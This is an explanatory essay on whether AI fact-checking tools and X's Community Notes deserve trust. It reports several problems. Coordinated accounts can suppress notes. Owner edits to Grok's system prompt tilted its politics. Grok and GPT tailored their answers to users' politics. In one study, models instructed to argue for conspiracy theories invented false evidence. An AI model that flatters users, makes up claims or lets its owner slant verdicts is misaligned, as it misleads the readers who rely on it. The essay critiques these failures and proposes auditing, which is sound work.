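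The typical collaborative note had five raters, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The participants were also unusually active and politically polarised. Nearly 5% of the suggestions were objections to using AI at all. Still, the experiment widened coverage, since about three-quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note.

Indicator found that the number of volunteers writing notes each month had fallen by 8.4%, although Japan was an exception. Truong and colleagues note that contributors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. If AI writers cover most of the posts where notes are easily approved, human writers may succeed less often and leave sooner, and X would lose them as raters too.

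A shortage of raters also makes manipulation easier. In the earlier example, Note B had nine "helpful" ratings from the ten people with a viewpoint of +1. Suppose the firm in Marlow Bay has three accounts that the software has placed on that side, and all three rate the note "not helpful". Approval on that side falls from 90% to 69%, and the note's helpfulness falls from 0.48 to about 0.38, so X doesn't show the note. The three accounts outweigh 90 people because the formula gives both sides equal weight and one side has few raters.

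Truong and colleagues tested such attacks by running X's real algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 20% of raters worked together against notes with a particular viewpoint, they suppressed all the helpful notes with that viewpoint and hardly affected other notes. In more polarised conditions, 5% of raters were enough to suppress nine in ten of the helpful notes they targeted. X discards the ratings of people who disagree too often with the final results, but a large enough group changes those results and so looks reliable.

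Across all of X, those percentages would mean tens of thousands of accounts, which is a lot even for a state. An attacker targeting a single note needs far fewer, provided X doesn't recognise the accounts as fake.

Real people can also try to sway note ratings without bots. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its owner's X posts as not helpful. The note had been visible, but it lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

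### Falsehoods that divide people

Even with plenty of honest raters, some accurate notes will fail because one side doesn't accept them. With the numbers used for Marlow Bay, a note that everyone on one side finds helpful still needs approval from more than 64% of the other side. A well-sourced note saying that nobody stole an election might get approval from 95% of one side and 40% of the other. Its helpfulness would be about 0.26, so X wouldn't show it.

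Truong and colleagues cite a study of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note. In 74% of cases, users never saw the note. Some of those notes may have had too few raters, and raters may have disagreed about others.

X could lower the threshold, but then it would show more notes that only one side trusts. Approval from both sides is the main reason to trust a note. The alternative is to accept that Community Notes works best on falsehoods few people are attached to, such as an old photograph with a new caption, and to use something else for the rest.

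Readers can't tell whether a post has no note because it is true, because nobody has checked it, or because an accurate note is stuck at 0.26. Slaughter and colleagues warn that people may come to see posts without notes as more accurate than they are, though their study couldn't test this. When Omar sees no note under the post about his water, he might reasonably conclude that nobody has found anything wrong with it.

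## What a truth-checking tool would need to deserve trust

A truth-checking tool deserves Omar's trust only if it is usually right and shows him when it might be wrong. He may trust a bad tool because it is fluent and quick, or reject a good one, as many people did in Ofcom's trial when they ignored labels that were always right. Advertising would make people trust good and bad tools alike, so it would be more useful to help them tell the difference.

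People currently struggle to resist a chatbot's wrong verdicts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots and rate their trust in each headline before and after, on a five-point scale. In the first of two experiments, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust by 0.93 points on average, and a wrong verdict lowered it by about as much (0.96). People resisted errors better on false headlines, where a correct verdict lowered trust by 0.78 and a wrong one raised it by 0.45. The chatbots were usually right, so the figures for wrong verdicts come from far fewer cases.

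### One owner for the feed, the chatbot and the notes

The most obvious danger is that a tool's owner will bias it. The New York Times (2026) describes xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, as the owner of X and the maker of Grok. Elon Musk's company therefore runs the feed where people see a post, the chatbot they ask about it, and the AI that writes more than half of the notes X shows.

The quickest way to change a chatbot is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that a company puts before every conversation. In May 2025 an xAI employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the line. xAI called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's prompts, according to IT-Online. The Decoder reported in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) that xAI had given the same explanation for an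 incident in February.

Other changes to Grok followed complaints from Musk. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that in June 2025 Grok answered that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI's prompt included instructions to give "politically incorrect" answers and, Fortune (2025) reported, to treat viewpoints from the media as biased. Grok now associated the left with more violence. Within days it had praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, but restored it on 15 July. Here & Now (2025) reports that after Musk objected to Grok naming misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, the answer changed to low fertility rates.

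The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 survey questions under each of its past prompts. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts did tilt Grok, though imprecisely.

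An owner's opinions can also enter a tool's answers through search. When AFP asked Grok 4 whether people should colonise Mars, the model first looked up Musk's posts on the subject.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of American politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. It used software that estimates which side a sentence's author supports. In February, the software rated 89% of the Republicans' Grokipedia biographies as more conservative than Wikipedia's versions, compared with 53% of the Democrats'. Politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative biographies on both sites, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The model may be writing about each politician as that politician's supporters would, although the software can't distinguish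 taking sides from describing someone's positions.

Koch and Posztos also checked whether Musk's allies were favoured. Republicans in races where his political group had spent at least $100,000 got no clear extra slant compared with Republicans in similar races. As the owner, Musk could presumably have helped particular candidates, but he apparently didn't in these races.

The best argument in X's defence is the design of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues say that the company's AI writer runs outside its internal systems, and users still have to approve its notes. Grok's replies have no such check and may be drawing people away from the notes. A working paper reported by Indicator found that note requests, writing and ratings all fell below their expected trends in the three months after Grok launched on X.

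### Political lean

A model can also lean politically without anyone intending it. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how the Washington Post put political questions to the models behind several chatbots in June 2026. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini tended to give both sides, according to Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but that it gave only left-leaning arguments even more often.

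In October, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 American election races, and told them not to hedge. It asked each model three times per race. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol named a major-party candidate in 1,111 answers, of which 1,082 were for Democrats. Grok 4.7 did so in 1,038 answers, of which 952 were for Republicans. Each model also refused more than 300 times.

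Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and that ChatGPT itself declines the question. The setup clearly affected the results. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43.

Neither test measures fact-checking. A model that picks a Democrat when forced to vote can still report the unemployment rate correctly. But its leaning might affect what it searches for, and Tapan Parikh of Convovo considers that part of the results more important.

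Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) provide more direct evidence in *@Grok Is This True?*, which collected about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool on X. Both tools rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts by Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and politically mixed crowds, so the difference isn't good evidence that the tools are biased. In a later version of the study, which *Fact-check?* cites, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%), though neither rate is very high.

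A tool can also give different answers depending on the user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT agreed with whoever was asking, while Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. An earlier release of Grok had accommodated both. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position for every user, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Two people could therefore ask the same tool about the same post and get different answers without knowing it.

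People seem to care about a tool's politics mainly when they choose it. Those who ask Grok for fact-checks are more often Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, built to search different news outlets. 89% of the liberals chose the left-leaning one, and 64% of the conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But in the experiment where everyone used both, a chatbot's politics made little difference to how far its verdicts moved people. The main exception was true headlines unwelcome to a person's own side, for which a politically distant chatbot raised trust less.

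Renault and colleagues found a partisan split in how people responded to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but no such split for Perplexity's. Grok's reputation may explain the difference, since Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots.

### Persuading people of falsehoods

Conversations with AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for it or against it. Belief started at about 55 on a 0-to-100 scale. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when arguing for it. The ordinary version was almost as persuasive in both directions and hardly ever refused. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those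 against it, so user ratings may be a poor measure of a tool's honesty.

The researchers then tried four newer models, telling them to argue for the theory and allowing them to invent evidence:

| Model | Change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

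GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which shows that a company can build a persuasive model that usually won't follow such an instruction. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11.0. Some of the remaining rise came from true facts that the model had selected to mislead, which a tool that checks one sentence at a time would miss.

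The damage was also reversible. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, and belief fell to about six points below its starting level. But people who use a dishonest tool outside a study won't automatically get that second conversation.

A tool could also become misleading without anyone intending it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive strategy was to supply lots of facts, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. But when one version of GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the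 errors were probably a by-product of packing in more claims. A company that trained its fact-checker to change as many minds as possible might therefore make it less accurate.

### Attackers who file reports

Many tools rely on users to report mistakes, so an operator can submit reports through the accounts it controls. Schroeder and colleagues admit that their AI shields have this weakness.

Suppose a shield in Marlow Bay hides any account that 50 people have reported. On Monday afternoon, the firm's hundred accounts all report the waterworks, so the shield hides the lead results that the waterworks publishes at five.

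The shield could give more weight to people whose past reports proved right, but a patient operator can earn a good record by reporting obvious spam. It seems safer to treat reports as tips and keep them out of the score until someone has investigated them. Investigating costs money, and companies may stop doing it. Koch and Posztos note that Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since about April 2026, although other AI systems had already cited it about 356,000 times. Ignoring users protects a tool from false reports but also leaves errors in place.

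### What to require, and how to check it

These dangers suggest eight requirements. People outside the company can test each of them, though some tests need its cooperation.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Sources that a reader can open | Open a random sample of links and see whether each page supports the sentence that cites it |
| Stated uncertainty, and no verdict when the evidence is thin | Collect the answers that the tool calls 90% certain and see whether about nine in ten prove right |
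| Published error rates by topic and language | Repeat the company's test with new claims, both true and false |
| Equal treatment of matched claims from opposing sides | Swap the parties in a claim, then the politics of the person asking, and compare the answers |
| Outside audit | Confirm that the auditors choose their own claims and can publish without the company's permission |
| Appeal and correction | Report known errors and time how long the company takes to fix them and record the change in public |
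| Privacy | Inspect what the tool sends, what the company stores and for how long |
| A choice of independent tools | See whether the tools have different owners, models and sources, and whether they make the same mistakes |

A general disclaimer doesn't satisfy the second requirement. Alt News' *You know nothing, Grok* reports that Grok, when asked whether it was dependable for fact-checks, answered that it was "not a fully dependable standalone source". That is accurate, but Omar needs to know which answers to doubt, and the disclaimer applies equally to an answer about the boiling point of water and one about last night's missile strike.

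To test whether a tool treats both sides equally, auditors should compare how often it is wrong about each side, not how many of each side's claims it calls false. If one party's supporters post more falsehoods this month, a fair tool will reject more of their posts. Comparing error rates requires a lot of claims. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 10% of true claims that favour one party and 16% of those that favour the other. With 200 true claims on each side, the margin of error on that six-point gap is about 6.6 points, so the gap could be chance. With 1,000 on each side, the margin is about 2.9 points, and the gap would be hard to dismiss.

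Audits also go out of date. xAI changed Grok's instructions at least three times in July 2025, so an audit from June would have described a different product. Auditors could rerun a fixed set of questions every day and look for sudden shifts in the answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a method for detecting ideological bias, using Grok 4's published prompt as the neutral baseline. Publishing prompts can help auditors detect bias, but it can't reveal a slant that comes from training.

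Privacy matters because questions can be revealing. Someone who asks whether a clinic reports its patients to the police has disclosed something a government or employer might want to know. A tool that has no data on who is asking also has less opportunity to flatter them.

Having several tools lets readers compare them. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. A reader who sees such a conflict has good reason to open the sources. But readers may instead pick the tool that agrees with them, which can make their information worse. In He and colleagues' experiments, the right-leaning chatbot correctly confirmed 80% to 86% of true headlines, and the left-leaning one 88% to 91%. Tools can also agree and be wrong, as two chatbots would if both found only Marlow Bay Today.

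### Who should set the standard

Someone has to decide how many errors are too many for a truth-checking tool. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. Negligence can be shown by examining the evidence the system could have used, whereas showing that it lied would require establishing what it believed, which may be impossible. Evans and colleagues wanted institutions to test systems before release and judge complaints afterwards.

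At noon in Marlow Bay, a chatbot would have had only one anonymous page to go on. It would have been negligent if it had stated as fact that the water had failed a lead test, but not if it had reported finding no evidence either way, even if the laboratory's results had later shown lead.

Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda. Schaul reports a similar fear among some Democrats, who worry that Donald Trump's executive order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" will push the models to the right. AI companies also write their own tests for political bias. According to Timoneda, OpenAI grades answers to about 500 prompts, each written with five different political slants, and Anthropic asks its models to argue opposite positions on paired prompts. These tests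 vary the question but not the person asking, so they could miss the differences between users that Timoneda found.

Critics object that nobody can be a neutral judge of truth. Governments want to stay in power, companies want customers, and even professional fact-checkers in Renault's study often gave the same post different verdicts. This is why Schroeder and colleagues prefer to judge accounts by how they behave.

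But much of the proposed standard doesn't need such a judge. A Republican and a Democrat can both see whether a link opens, whether the page contains the quoted number, and whether the tool gave two users different answers. They can also compare the tool's past predictions, and how certain it was of them, with later evidence such as an official election result or a laboratory record. These checks would catch many of the failures described in this section, including citations for claims that don't appear in the cited source.

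Testing these tools would still require judgement, because someone has to choose the test claims and grade the answers to difficult ones. Several organisations with different funders and politics could each do this and publish their results. A tool that they all fail is probably bad, and readers should also know if the results split along party lines. This is slower and messier than issuing a single certificate, but much harder for one government or company to control.

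### A contested claim about a war

Wars are a hard test for all these requirements. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a flood of AI-generated strike footage and pictures recycled from other conflicts.

In this invented example, two countries, Tarn and Vessia, are at war. One morning a post appears with a video of a burning building and the words "Tarn bombed Lissow hospital last night and murdered 300 patients." A reader asks a tool whether it is true. The post makes several claims, and the evidence for each is different:

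| Claim | Evidence that morning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion damaged the hospital | A dated satellite picture and a news agency reporter at the scene | True |
| The video shows it | The same video was online two years ago, from another city | False |
| 300 people died | Vessia's government says 300; the hospital's director told the reporter "at least 40" | People died, but the number is uncertain |
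| Tarn did it | Tarn blames a stray Vessian air-defence missile; nobody has published an examination of the fragments | Not known |
| It was murder | Depends on who fired, at what and why | No verdict yet |

A trustworthy answer might read: "An explosion did damage Lissow hospital last night, and people died. The video is two years old and from another city. The hospital's director reports at least 40 deaths and Vessia's government reports 300, but no independent count exists. Each side blames the other, and I found no published evidence that settles who was responsible. Examining the missile fragments could settle it."

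The answer should link to the satellite picture, the reporter's article, the earlier copy of the video and both governments' statements, and point out that both governments are parties to the war. It shouldn't call the whole post false just because the video is old, since that would suggest the hospital is undamaged, or call it all unverified, since that would withhold what is known.

An auditor could then swap the two countries' names throughout the post and the evidence, and the verdicts should stay the same. They should also stay the same if the user has just mentioned a brother in Vessia's army, although the tool might reasonably phrase them more gently.

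If on Thursday independent investigators identify the fragments as part of a Tarn missile, the tool should update its answer, date the change and keep the old version visible. Telling everyone who asked earlier is harder, because the company would have to keep a record of who asked about the war. To avoid that, the reader's own phone could store the question and check for a new answer.
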